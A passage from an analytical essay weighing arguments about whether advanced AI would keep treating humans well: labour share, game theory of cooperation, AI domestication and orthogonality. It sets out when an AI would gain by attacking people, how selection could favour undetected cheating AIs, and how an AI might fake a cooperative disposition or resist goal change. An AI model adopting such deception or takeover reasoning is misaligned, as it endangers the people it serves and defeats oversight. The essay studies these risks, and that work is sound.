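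Other measures count income differently, so their levels differ, but they show the same trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* reports that workers received 71.3% of corporate income in the first quarter, down from 77.8% in early 2020 and 79.1% in 1979.

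Most of the decline happened before AI could do much office work, so these figures don't show that AI caused it. Economists usually blame older causes, including weaker unions, cheap imports and the growth of a few very profitable companies. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, finds that the fall since the pandemic resembles earlier ones, with little evidence of anything new.

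Some of the decline in labor's share also reflects how income is classified. In econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein reports an estimate by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that about a third of the decline comes from business owners who now take their pay as profit for tax reasons. Bernstein thinks the rest is still due to workers' weak bargaining power.

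AI may be starting to make institutions less dependent on people. Technology companies earn about 30% of the profits of the large companies in the S&P 500, up from less than 20% before the pandemic, and much of this comes from the AI boom. These companies employ few people for their size. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about six times as much profit as Walmart last year with fewer than a tenth as many employees.

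Even so, a fall of about eight percentage points in 56 years is slow. At that rate, workers' share would take more than 300 years to reach zero. The pessimists' argument therefore depends on AI speeding up the decline enormously, and these figures don't show that it will. The figures also don't measure political influence or include what workers gain from owning stock.

### Could voters act in time?

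Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe include only feedback that makes matters worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He points out that people organise against changes they dislike, and react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Savers who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. People who expect AI to make them powerless could likewise start resisting long before it does.

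This is probably the best reply, because it relies on people acting while institutions still need them. There are already signs of people doing so. According to the Hindustan Times article, anger about pay that lagged behind prices helped the Democrats win big in the 2026 midterm elections. An investment strategist quoted in the article expects politics to limit how far workers' share can fall.

But American workers' share of income has been falling for half a century, and voters haven't reversed it. Perhaps they cared less because most were still getting richer, and sudden job losses would provoke a stronger reaction. Even so, people have the most leverage now, when the harm is hardest to see, and a country that restrained AI on its own might fear falling behind its rivals. Jedlička doesn't promise a good outcome, and thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from how people react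 to the prospect of advanced AI, as well as from AI itself.

### Spreading the ownership

If profits replace wages, people could live on profits, perhaps through a public fund that owns shares in AI companies. Alaska has done something similar since 1982, paying residents an annual dividend from a fund built with oil revenue.

In 2016, after oil prices slumped, Alaska's governor vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017 because the dividend depends on the annual budget, like other spending. Mike Dunleavy then won the governorship promising full dividends, but the legislature still paid less than the old formula required. The fund itself is safer because the state constitution bars legislators from spending its principal.

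Alaskans still get a dividend after more than forty years, which is encouraging, but they lost part of it even though they could vote and the state needed their work. A public fund could keep people comfortable in a world run by AI, but it would give them control only if they could also decide how the companies behaved.

### People whom states already support

Rich countries support children, pensioners and severely disabled people, many of whom will never produce anything a government could tax. Institutions therefore look after people for reasons besides their usefulness. However, these groups have relatives who work, and most workers expect to grow old. If nearly everyone were unproductive, few productive people would be left to insist on decent treatment for the rest.

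A constitution could turn that treatment into a right, but somebody has to enforce it. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech and of the press, but within two years Stalin's police had shot hundreds of thousands of people. A constitution works better where judges, officials and soldiers are willing to defy a government that violates it. Developers might train AI police and officials to refuse illegal orders, which would replace some of the protection that people now provide. But this would take deliberate work on alignment, and it would not protect anyone from a government that changed the law first.

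### An AI for every citizen

People might also keep their influence by having AIs act for them. In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith says that human labour will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive with AI for almost every kind of work. But he separates labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard's work serves the parents' values. Similarly, each person might have an AI that earns money, negotiates and lobbies on their behalf. Carlsmith finds this picture strange and thinks it has many problems.

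One problem is that the AIs would have to be loyal to their users and not to the companies that made them. Another is that even a loyal AI can bargain only with what its user has. An AI with little computing power, acting for someone with no savings, could do little for that person even if it bargained well.

Carlsmith also worries that good values might themselves be a handicap. Someone who wants leisure, or time to think, uses resources that a rival could spend on growing. If both sides would lose from a race, their AIs could agree to slow down. But he imagines "locust-like" agents that care only about growing as fast as possible, and they would have no reason to agree.

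Loyal AIs would be most useful early on. They could read every bill and tell people which ones would weaken the public's influence, and they could help millions of voters organise while the government still needed their taxes.

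## Why cooperation evolves and whether it would extend to people

People who expect values to converge think agents that work together beat agents that fight, so a competitive world should fill up with cooperative minds, whether evolution or engineers made them. Their argument doesn't depend on anyone's bargaining power.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, made this case in a talk in San Diego in December 2025, in answer to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*. The essay warns that fierce competition strips away every value that doesn't help its owner compete. Millidge replies that human values came from fierce competition. A group is much stronger than any one member, so evolution favoured whatever held groups together. Affection makes people help their friends, who help them in turn. Anger makes people punish cheats. Even envy is useful, because it stops anyone from becoming powerful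 enough to ignore everybody else. Societies then turned these drives into ideas they could teach, such as duty and justice, and later liberalism, which lets people who disagree about religion do business together. Other animals also show affection and play, so Millidge suspects that little of this is unique to humans and that a society of AIs might reinvent much of it.

He also points out that plankton compete ruthlessly in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no super-plankton has replaced all the others. This is a fair answer to the fear that competition makes everything alike, but it doesn't show that competition leads to kindness, since many plankton eat one another.

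Millidge limits his claim to a world with many AIs. He agrees with the pessimists that if one AI became a singleton, the outcome would depend entirely on whether its developers had aligned it.

### When patience keeps the peace

The mathematics behind this hope is the theory of repeated games. In Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack, but that reasoning assumes they play only once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the game's inventors had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in 1950. The two men cooperated with each other in 60 of the rounds.

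An agent gets a payoff of *T* for attacking a peaceful partner, *R* for mutual peace, and *P* for mutual attack. As before, each period counts for *d* times as much as the one before it, so a more patient agent has a higher *d*. Suppose both sides keep the peace until somebody attacks, then attack forever. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* calls this the grim strategy.

An agent that keeps the peace gets *R* in every period, which is worth *R* / (1 − *d*) in total. An agent that attacks gets *T* once and *P* in every later period, which is worth *T* + *dP* / (1 − *d*). Peace is at least as good if

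*R* / (1 − *d*) ≥ *T* + *dP* / (1 − *d*)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*) and rearranging gives

*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

With Salib and Goldstein's payoffs of 5,000, 3,000 and 1,000, the threshold is 2,000 / 4,000, or 0.5, so two agents can keep the peace if each cares about the next period at least half as much as about this one.

Taylor and Nowak (2007), in *Transforming the Dilemma*, derive almost the same condition from an evolutionary model, in which the chance of another round replaces patience. When both matter, they are multiplied together. If an AI has a *d* of 0.9 but sees only a 50% chance that it will still have to deal with people next period, it should act as if its *d* were 0.45, and attack.

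The formula also assumes that the victim can hit back forever, which holds the attacker down to 1,000 per period. An attacker that wins outright might do better. If it could keep 2,000 per period, *d* would have to be at least 2,000 / 3,000, or 0.67, for peace to hold. For an agent with a *d* of 0.6, peace is worth 7,500. Attacking is worth 6,500 if the agent gets 1,000 per period afterwards, but 8,000 if it gets 2,000.

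If the attacker gets 2,900 per period afterwards, the threshold is 0.95. At 3,000 the threshold reaches 1, and no amount of patience sustains peace, because the attacker takes its 5,000 and then does as well every period as it would have done without attacking. Millidge expects AIs to be patient because they don't age, and he thinks this favours cooperation. But patience favours cooperation only if defeating humanity would cause the AI a lasting loss. If the AI would be better off without people, patience gives it more reason to attack.

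Cooperation can also break down when both sides know which round will be the last. Nobody can punish an attack in that round, so both sides attack. Since that attack will come anyway, neither side has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real people often ignore this logic, as the two colleagues did in 1950. But an AI that could predict when people would lose the ability to retaliate would know which round was the last.

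As in the stag hunt, peace isn't guaranteed even when the condition holds. Taylor and Nowak show that a population that always attacks is also stable, because a lone cooperator in it gets exploited.

### Tit-for-tat and its successors

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to send him programs that would play the repeated game against one another. His payoffs were Salib and Goldstein's divided by a thousand. The simplest strategy, tit-for-tat, won both of his tournaments, as Nowak (2006) recounts in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*. Tit-for-tat opens by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

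Tit-for-tat never scores more than its opponent. It won the tournaments on total points because it got so many programs to cooperate with it, while the aggressive programs lowered each other's scores. This is probably the best-known evidence that cooperation wins. But every program had the same powers, and none could disable an opponent or take its points, so a betrayed program could always retaliate.

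Tit-for-tat also handles mistakes badly, because one accidental betrayal can start a long series of reprisals. Nowak describes a more forgiving version that sometimes cooperates after a betrayal, with probability 1 − *c*/*b*, where *c* is what the helper loses by cooperating and *b* is what the recipient gains. If the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, this strategy forgives two betrayals in three. Millidge can fairly cite this result, since it means that selection can favour forgiveness as well as retaliation.

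Nowak then gives five ways in which natural selection can favour helping others, each with a simple condition:

| Mechanism | Condition | What the letters mean |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | *r* > *c*/*b* | *r* is the chance that two relatives share a gene |
| Direct reciprocity | *w* > *c*/*b* | *w* is the chance that the same two will meet again |
| Indirect reciprocity | *q* > *c*/*b* | *q* is the chance of knowing someone's reputation |
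| Network reciprocity | *b*/*c* > *k* | *k* is the average number of neighbours |
| Group selection | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m* | *n* is the largest group size and *m* the number of groups |

A favour that lowers the giver's fitness by 1 unit and raises the recipient's by 3 can therefore spread between brothers, whose *r* is 1/2, but not between cousins, whose *r* is 1/8.

Most of these mechanisms work better among AIs than between AIs and people. Copies of one model are like identical twins, so kin selection would favour almost any help between them that benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper. It would not extend to people, who are not related to AIs in this sense.

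Nowak points out that direct reciprocity requires both sides to be able to help each other. Suppose an AI gives up 1 unit of value a month by leaving people the land and power they need, and their help is worth 3 units a month to it. Cooperation can last if the chance of dealing with them again is above one third. If their help is worth only 1.1 units, the chance must be above 91%. If it is worth less than 1 unit, cooperation can't last even if the AI is certain to deal with them again.

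Reputation looks more promising, because an AI might treat people well to impress other AIs. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) ran an evolutionary model that settled on a simple rule for reputations. Helping a good individual or refusing to help a bad one earns a good reputation, while helping a bad individual earns a bad reputation. Under this rule, whether an AI gains standing by helping people depends on how other AIs see people. If they came to see people as bad, perhaps because people had tried to shut some AIs down, an AI that helped people would lose standing.

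The last two conditions are easier to meet when neighbourhoods are small and when there are many small groups. For an AI with a thousand contacts, a favour would have to help the recipient more than a thousand times as much as it hurt the giver. If four companies ran a million agents in four equal groups, the group condition would require that ratio to exceed 62,501. The model is too simple to apply literally to the AI industry, but it suggests that a few huge blocs of AIs are a poor setting for cooperation to evolve in these ways. Group selection would protect people only if groups that included them did better than groups of AIs alone.

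### Millidge's six conditions

Millidge doesn't claim that cooperative values evolve everywhere. He names six conditions for them, which look quite different depending on whether the other party is an AI or a person:

| Condition | AIs among themselves | AIs and people |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Plausible while several developers stay close together | Fails once AIs are much stronger, unless other AIs side with people |
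| Gains for both sides | Likely, though AIs with one goal each have less to trade | Lasts while people's help is worth more than what they use |
| Deception kept in check | Good prospects if AIs can inspect each other | Lopsided, since people may be easier to read than AIs |
| Memory and reputation | Very good, since AIs can keep complete records | Helps only if other AIs care how people fare |
| Communication | Fast, perhaps by exchanging internal states directly | Possible, but slow |
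| Limited computing power | Uncertain | Likely to fail early, since people are easier to predict than AIs |

The condition about computing power is the least obvious and may matter most. Millidge thinks of values as shortcuts. It is hard for people to work out whether each theft would benefit them, so they settle on "don't steal", which is right often enough. An AI that could do the calculation every time wouldn't need the rule. Millidge thinks such AIs might still cooperate, perhaps always, but they would not have values in the moral philosopher's sense.

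Even an agent that isn't superintelligent can stop cooperating when cooperation no longer benefits it. If a furniture maker is warm towards her timber supplier only because she needs timber, her warmth will probably end when she finds a cheaper supplier. If she has become fond of him, she will still visit him in hospital after he retires. Evolution gave people both kinds of motive, and only fondness would protect people who had nothing left to offer. Training might give an AI something like fondness, or only a tendency to cooperate while it benefits. Game theory can't settle which, because both motives lead to the same behaviour for as long as cooperation benefits the AI.

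Millidge describes people as sitting on the sidelines while AIs cooperate at speeds humans can't match, and he hopes brain implants might let people join in. He also wants developers to align as many AIs as possible, so that the decent majority can band together against the rest. He admits that he doesn't "really have good answers" about what to do in a world of many AIs. His advice may be good, but it requires a special effort at alignment, so it gives little support to the idea that AI is safe by default.

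### What nearly every society approves of

If cooperation shapes values, human societies that developed far apart should approve of similar things. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry has tested this. He argues that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, and he predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour:

- helping relatives
- loyalty to one's group
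- returning favours
- bravery
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed goods fairly
- respecting what others already possess

In a 2019 study, Curry and two colleagues searched anthropologists' records from 60 societies and found 962 moral judgements about these seven kinds of behaviour, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. A later computer analysis of records from 196 more societies again found most of the seven in most places.

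This is strong support for the claim that human moralities share a core concerned with cooperation, but weaker support for the claim that any intelligent agent would end up with the same core. All 60 societies are human, with the same kind of brain and the same long childhood, so they are closer to 60 versions of one case than to 60 separate cases. The exception is also a little worrying, because it involves someone strong enough not to fear retaliation.

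The list also doesn't specify who deserves the good behaviour. Loyalty and bravery are most useful in a fight with another group, and a people could regularly raid its neighbours while approving of all seven behaviours.

### Good to each other

In 1835 about 900 Māori from two tribes sailed to the Chatham Islands, some 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. About 1,700 Moriori lived there, under a law that had forbidden killing for centuries. At a council, the Moriori decided to keep their law and offer to share the islands. The newcomers killed roughly 300 of them and enslaved the rest. By 1870 only about a hundred Moriori were left, though their descendants live there today.

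The Moriori and their invaders were both cooperative by Curry's standard. The invaders had to work together in a disciplined way to take the islands. The Moriori's kindness did not make the invaders kind, because the invaders didn't regard the Moriori as part of their community.

Cooperation can harm outsiders without any hostility. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* considers how Nowak's five mechanisms might explain why the cells of a tumour help one another. Better cooperation among these cells is worse for the patient. The process Millidge describes could similarly produce AIs that are honest, generous and forgiving with one another but disastrous for people.

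### Partners of different species

Biology also gives some reason for comfort, because cooperation can arise between parties that differ far more than Māori and Moriori. *Evolution of Cooperation*, a paper on the mathematics of kinship and reciprocity, gives the example of plants and their pollinators. A bee and a flower share no values and can't make promises, but they have depended on each other for a very long time. Biologists call this mutualism, and people and AIs wouldn't need to be alike to have such a relationship.

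Mutualism tends to last while each partner supplies something the other can't easily get elsewhere. Many plants feed sugar to fungi in their roots, and the fungi supply phosphorus in return. When a farmer fertilises the field, the plants typically give the fungi less. Some ants guard aphids from predators and drink the sugary liquid the aphids produce, but may eat the aphids when they need protein more than sugar. People who supplied AIs with some service would be in much the same position as the aphids, because the AIs might harm them if they came to need something else more than that service.

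By-product mutualism doesn't depend on anyone returning a favour. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse*, a study of reindeer that suckle one another's calves, lists it as a separate route to cooperation. An animal that huddles in a group for warmth, for example, also warms its neighbours. AIs that kept power stations running for their own use might likewise leave people with plenty of electricity. That could go on for a long time without any AI caring about people, but it would stop as soon as the AIs had a use for all the power.

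### Wild AIs and domesticated ones

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that competition will make AIs selfish. Natural selection occurs whenever individuals differ, some spread more than others, and their successors inherit the differences. AIs meet these conditions, since companies copy the successful ones and drop the rest. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps an AI spread at others' expense, whatever the AI intends. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will probably earn more, and other companies will copy it.

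Hendrycks accepts that evolution also produces cooperation, and he discusses several of the same mechanisms as Nowak. He thinks AIs may well cooperate with one another. But he expects reciprocity with people to fade once people have little to offer, and kin and group selection to make AIs favour their own kind.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AIs meet the three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet them too, and many breeds are meek and obedient, because people decide which dogs have puppies and don't breed from those that bite. Whether something is domesticated depends on who controls its reproduction. GPT-5 came from people choosing what to build and release, not from GPT-4 competing in the wild, and people can reject AIs that seem power-hungry.

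Boudry and Friederich also deny that commercial competition must erode safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish airlines for crashes. They mention Pan Am, whose security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. They admit that AI has many more uses than an aircraft and that its makers understand it less well than aircraft makers understand aircraft, but they point out that farmers bred plants for thousands of years without knowing about genes.

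Boudry and Friederich are right that Hendrycks moves too quickly from selection to selfishness. But a breeder can select only for what he notices. They themselves quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of an AI. Ninety are honest, eight cheat clumsily, and two cheat so well that nobody can tell. The developer discards the eight it catches and picks the version with the best score, which is likely to be one of the two undetected cheats, even though nobody wanted a cheat and the selection wasn't blind.

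Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that hides its selfishness from its breeders. They answer that such an AI must already be selfish to want to hide it, so the example doesn't explain how selection would create selfishness. This is a reasonable reply to Hendrycks, but the selfishness could come from something other than selection, such as instrumental convergence, which they explicitly leave aside.

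Boudry and Friederich's reply supports Millidge less than it seems to. If AIs stay tame because people control their breeding, people's safety depends on good breeders, customers and regulators, which is the institutional argument again. Millidge is describing AIs that compete among themselves and work out their own terms. Boudry and Friederich call AIs "feral" once they copy themselves without supervision, and they agree with Hendrycks that feral AIs competing for resources would be a grave danger. They add that very intelligent AIs would probably plan their own development rather than leave it to natural selection. But then these AIs' successors would have whatever traits the AIs wanted, which might not include kindness to people.

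### Taking turns

A more ambitious argument is that a sufficiently intelligent AI would share with weaker players because hoarding is bad strategy. In *MAD Chairs*, Santos-Lang and Homan (2025) study a game with more players than seats. Everyone picks a seat at the same time, and only those who sit alone win.

Suppose three lorries come to a timber yard every morning. The yard has two loading bays, and two lorries in the same bay block each other, so at most one lorry can load each day. Under what Santos-Lang and Homan call the caste strategy, the same lorry always gets a bay to itself while the other two block each other. Under turn-taking, the drivers keep track of who owes whom, and the one who is owed most loads next, so each loads one day in three.

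Santos-Lang and Homan prove that if turn-taking and caste are the only two strategies, and players switch whenever it improves their long-run results, everyone ends up taking turns. The player at the bottom of a caste never wins, so it has reason to switch, and the proof works up from there. They conclude that an AI that treated people as pets would be playing badly. When they asked several language models for advice on the game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, suggested the caste strategy.

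The proof covers only those two strategies. Two drivers could also agree to treat the third as hopeless and alternate between themselves, so that each loads every other day. Santos-Lang and Homan call this "gaslighting". They think the victim could break up the agreement by always driving into the bay of the weaker conspirator, who would then do better to change sides. That seems plausible, but they don't prove it.

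The larger problem is the assumption that any driver can always block any other. Santos-Lang and Homan make this assumption deliberately, because they think no defence can prevent retaliation forever. If one driver had a bulldozer that could push the other lorries out of the bay, that driver would load every day, and the others could not enforce repayment even if they kept accounts of what they were owed.

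Santos-Lang has since run tournaments between programs that divide scarce resources, much as Axelrod did for the prisoner's dilemma. *Down with the Old orthogonality thesis, up with the New*, a post announcing the results, reports that turn-taking won and that hoarding backfired against it. The post claims that this refutes Bostrom's view that most goals give an AI reason to acquire resources, and challenges him to name a hoarding strategy that would win. One reader replied that the players in such experiments are all alike, whereas a Pharaoh who was born strong could hoard successfully against any coalition of turn-takers. The reader is right, and Bostrom had already said that grabbing resources might not benefit an agent among equals. The tournaments are useful evidence about how AIs of similar strength might share resources, but they don't test what a much stronger AI would do.

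They also suggest that people might fare badly among AIs that share fairly. *Why we might freely relinquish our autonomy to AI*, an unsigned summary, says that the winning strategy requires more bookkeeping than a human mind can manage, so people can use it only by letting an AI tell them what to do. As more players follow such advice, those who decide for themselves get less and less, and the players who follow it gain a reason to ban independent choices. A driver at the timber yard could keep her turn only if she let a machine choose her bay every morning.

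## Whether greater intelligence brings better values

Trade, reputation and turn-taking give an AI reason to treat people well only while it benefits from doing so. Some people think a sufficiently intelligent AI would see what is right and do it, even for people who could neither reward nor punish it.

Yampolskiy describes a popular argument from history that people became less violent and more inclusive as their knowledge and culture advanced, so a superintelligence should be kinder still. The record is mixed. Nearly every country has abolished slavery, but people now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, several times as many as in 1960. The trend is weakest in how people treat creatures far less intelligent than themselves, and people would be in that position relative to a superintelligence.

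### Four premises

The claim needs more than a link between intelligence and moral knowledge:

1. There are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, or at least values that all careful thinkers would end up sharing.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent finds them.
3. Finding them moves the agent to act on them.
4. They include regard for people.

Any of these could fail even if the others were sound. Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing agent, which wants discounts, becomes far more intelligent than any person. If there are no moral truths and no values that all thinkers would share, it could want to do right and still have nothing to discover. If there are such truths, intelligence might not be enough to find them, since perhaps only a creature that has felt pain can understand what is bad about it. Or the agent might be able to explain very well why deceiving suppliers is wrong,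 but keep deceiving them because it still wants discounts.

The fourth premise can fail even if the AI is morally perfect. Suppose the moral truth is that pleasure is the only good, whoever feels it. The AI should then turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", Bostrom's name for whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure. That arrangement would produce more pleasure than human brains do, so the AI would use human brains as raw material for it.

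The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the combination of the first three premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order". In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he doubts that it is true but thinks nobody can rule it out, so it should lower our estimate of the risk from AI somewhat. How much it should do so depends on how likely all four premises are to be true together. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, should give the whole argument a 24% chance. To be 90% confident in the argument, they would have to be about 97% confident in each premise.

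### Three routes to benevolence

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways intelligence might lead an AI to treat people well. The AI might do so as a means to its other goals, acquire a lasting disposition to be benevolent, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that these routes are either insufficient or unlikely to work in a highly intelligent AI unless developers design for them.

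Joshua Fox gives some of the reasoning in *Benevolence* (2012), an entry he edited for LessWrong's wiki. Benevolence as a means to other goals is useful to an AI only while people have roughly as much power as it does, and trade and reciprocity have the same limit.

A lasting disposition to cooperate looks more promising, because it could survive the circumstances that produced it. People prefer to deal with someone who is truly kind over someone who calculates each time whether kindness is worth it, so an AI might gain by making itself an agent that never cheats. It would then stay honest even after people became weak. But it would have to make this change while it still needed people's trust, and people would have to be able to tell a real change from a pretence, since an AI that could fake the disposition would get the same trust and remain free to cheat later.

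Fox notes that humans sometimes come to value benevolence for its own sake, a moral shift that Kant described. He thinks a powerful AI is unlikely to make this shift, because changing its goals would usually make it less likely to achieve its current ones.

In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (2010) replies to a talk in which Fox made a similar case. Cannon agrees that nobody should count on benevolence emerging by itself, but he disputes some of Fox's arguments. Fox had cited people's treatment of horses as evidence that the strong are kind to the weak only while it is useful. Cannon answers that the animal rights movement is becoming more influential. The movement does show that some powerful creatures come to care about weaker ones that can't repay them. But its members could already feel sympathy, and the movement did little for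 most working horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, after cars and tractors replaced them.

Cannon also asks whether an AI could win at chess or make money if it destroyed the society in which chess and money exist. This is a good point about those goals, since an AI needs other people's money to get rich, but it doesn't apply to an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. His best objection is that real minds have competing goals, whose influence changes with circumstances. Fox's argument about preserving goals works best for an agent with one settled goal. An agent with several might change its priorities over time, as people do. Cannon would still need a reason to expect those changes to favour people.

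### Why an agent might keep a bad goal

Häggström explains the usual argument for stable goals by imagining an AI that maximises paperclips and considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would produce fewer, so it keeps its original goal.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent AI couldn't rise above this narrow standard. Häggström answered that if an AI gave up making paperclips because it had found something worthier, paperclips would never have been its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later conceded that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a fixed final goal, which his opponents deny.

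He allows for exceptions. A stronger AI might capture the paperclip maximiser, offer it 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips to rewrite itself to care about ecosystems, and threaten to destroy it and its paperclips if it refuses. The maximiser should accept. But this is a change of goal under pressure, and a stronger AI with worse goals could make the same offer. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft paper on decision theory, partly supports the general argument. It finds that even an agent with randomly chosen desires has some bias towards preserving them, but that such biases support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

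### Two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They say the claim that AI will escape human control is about general intelligence, the kind people have, only more of it, while the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. If the two premises are about different kinds of intelligence, no conclusion follows from them.

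Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++. Pessimists expect it to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. Since this requires it to think about the world outside the game, Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. An adult playing against a child can see that the point of the game is for both to enjoy it, and may let the child win.

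In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung answers that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals but not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might give the best available answer to any ethical question and still not want to act on it. It could reflect on its goals, but it would usually have no motive to change them. Häggström makes a similar point about the Go program, which could easily work out that killing everyone would cause suffering, but this wouldn't deter it because suffering doesn't affect how many games it wins.

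Dung is right that Müller and Cannon's argument needs the premise that discovering moral truths would move a general intelligence to act on them. They show only that it could discover such truths, if there are any. They do mention that the discovery might move it to act, and they doubt that an agent could have moral insight without moral motivation.

They also have a fair point that people sometimes revise their goals after thinking about them. Dung suggests that our truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which we don't revise. But hunger strikers have starved themselves to death for a cause, so people can at least overrule these drives after reflection. His other suggestion, that AIs may differ from people in this respect, is more plausible.

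Peter Railton, another philosopher, suggests more modestly that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning about the world in general depend on each other. He cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, a superintelligence without morals would be possible but hard to build. Dung again replies that having moral ability doesn't mean having moral motivation. That reply is insufficient if "responding" to someone's interests includes being moved by them. Unlike an argument about definitions, Railton's view is a claim about what training tends to produce, so experiments could support or undermine it.

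### A brilliant person without empathy

A brilliant swindler who robs lonely pensioners may gain their trust by understanding exactly how they feel. He may also be able to explain very well why robbing them is wrong. More intelligence would make him a better swindler, but it would not obviously make him more likely to stop.

Some philosophers, called moral internalists, deny that the swindler really believes he is doing wrong. They think that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated, to some extent, to do it. On their view, the swindler applies the word "wrong" to what other people call wrong, without judging it wrong himself.

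Dung argues that even if internalism is true, it doesn't protect us, because it concerns what counts as a moral judgement, not what greater intelligence will cause. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, an internalist can conclude only that it didn't mean what it said. Many internalists also hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can outweigh them.

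Dung also cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Only 41% said the same of internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% of these specialists would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the true figure is probably lower.

Defenders of the link between intelligence and goodness could instead say that the swindler doesn't fully understand what he is doing. The philosopher David Pearce takes this view in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), which describes a "full-spectrum" superintelligence that understands what experiences are like from the inside as well as it understands physics. He compares it to people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own body when they see somebody else touched. A mind with a perfect version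 of this ability would feel any pain it caused as its own, so it wouldn't hurt anyone needlessly.

Pearce therefore regards callousness as an intellectual failure. The swindler makes the mistake of treating himself as the centre of the world, and so do the rest of us to a lesser degree, because natural selection favoured creatures that made it. IQ tests don't detect this mistake, so a sociopath can score very well.

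Pearce's argument has some force, since the swindler lacks a kind of knowledge that his victims have. But an AI may not need that knowledge to predict people. In a comment on an extract from Pearce's essay, *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019), G Gordon Worley III objects that people feel empathy because they use the same mental machinery to understand others as to understand themselves. A superintelligence might work differently, and might forecast grief accurately without feeling any. Even a mind that shared everyone's pain could relieve its own distress by ignoring other people, as people do when they turn off upsetting news.

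Pearce himself says that an AI with no feelings might convert the world's matter into pure bliss or pure misery without understanding why that mattered. The blog's author, replying to Worley, agrees that such an AI could take over the world. So Pearce argues that one kind of superintelligence would be benevolent, but his argument doesn't show that companies will build that kind.

Even a benevolent superintelligence would not necessarily favour humans. Pearce finds it unclear why one would want "omnivorous killer apes" like us to remain on Earth in our present form. He thinks it wouldn't hurt us needlessly, but it might turn our matter and energy into "a blissful smart angel". His view therefore supports the first three premises but weakens the fourth.

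### Whether intelligence needs values

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the most recent attack on the orthogonality thesis, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026) argues that no agent could be intelligent without having many values. He starts from the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts are relevant to a decision. A chess game with about 30 possible moves a turn and 60 turns allows roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences of moves, too many for any computer to examine, and the real world allows far more.

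Heylighen concludes that an AI obsessed with one goal would be too inflexible to be very intelligent. Living things don't have to consider everything, because their values direct their attention. An animal spits out a bitter berry without first investigating whether it is poisonous. Heylighen thinks an AI that cared only about paperclips would have no such guidance. To remove every obstacle to its goal, it would have to consider rust, termites and hurricanes as well as people, and then all the ways its remedies might interfere with one another.

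AlphaZero is a counterexample to part of this argument. Its developers rewarded it for the results of its games, and it became better at chess than any human without examining anything like 10<sup>88</sup> sequences. It learned which positions were promising. One could call these preferences values, but they all served the goal of winning. Heylighen is probably right that an intelligent agent needs a rich sense of what is relevant, but the swindler has one too and uses it to find victims. Heylighen's other reason for optimism, that language models absorb human values from the text they learn from, depends on how people build AIs now and wouldn't apply to every intelligent agent.

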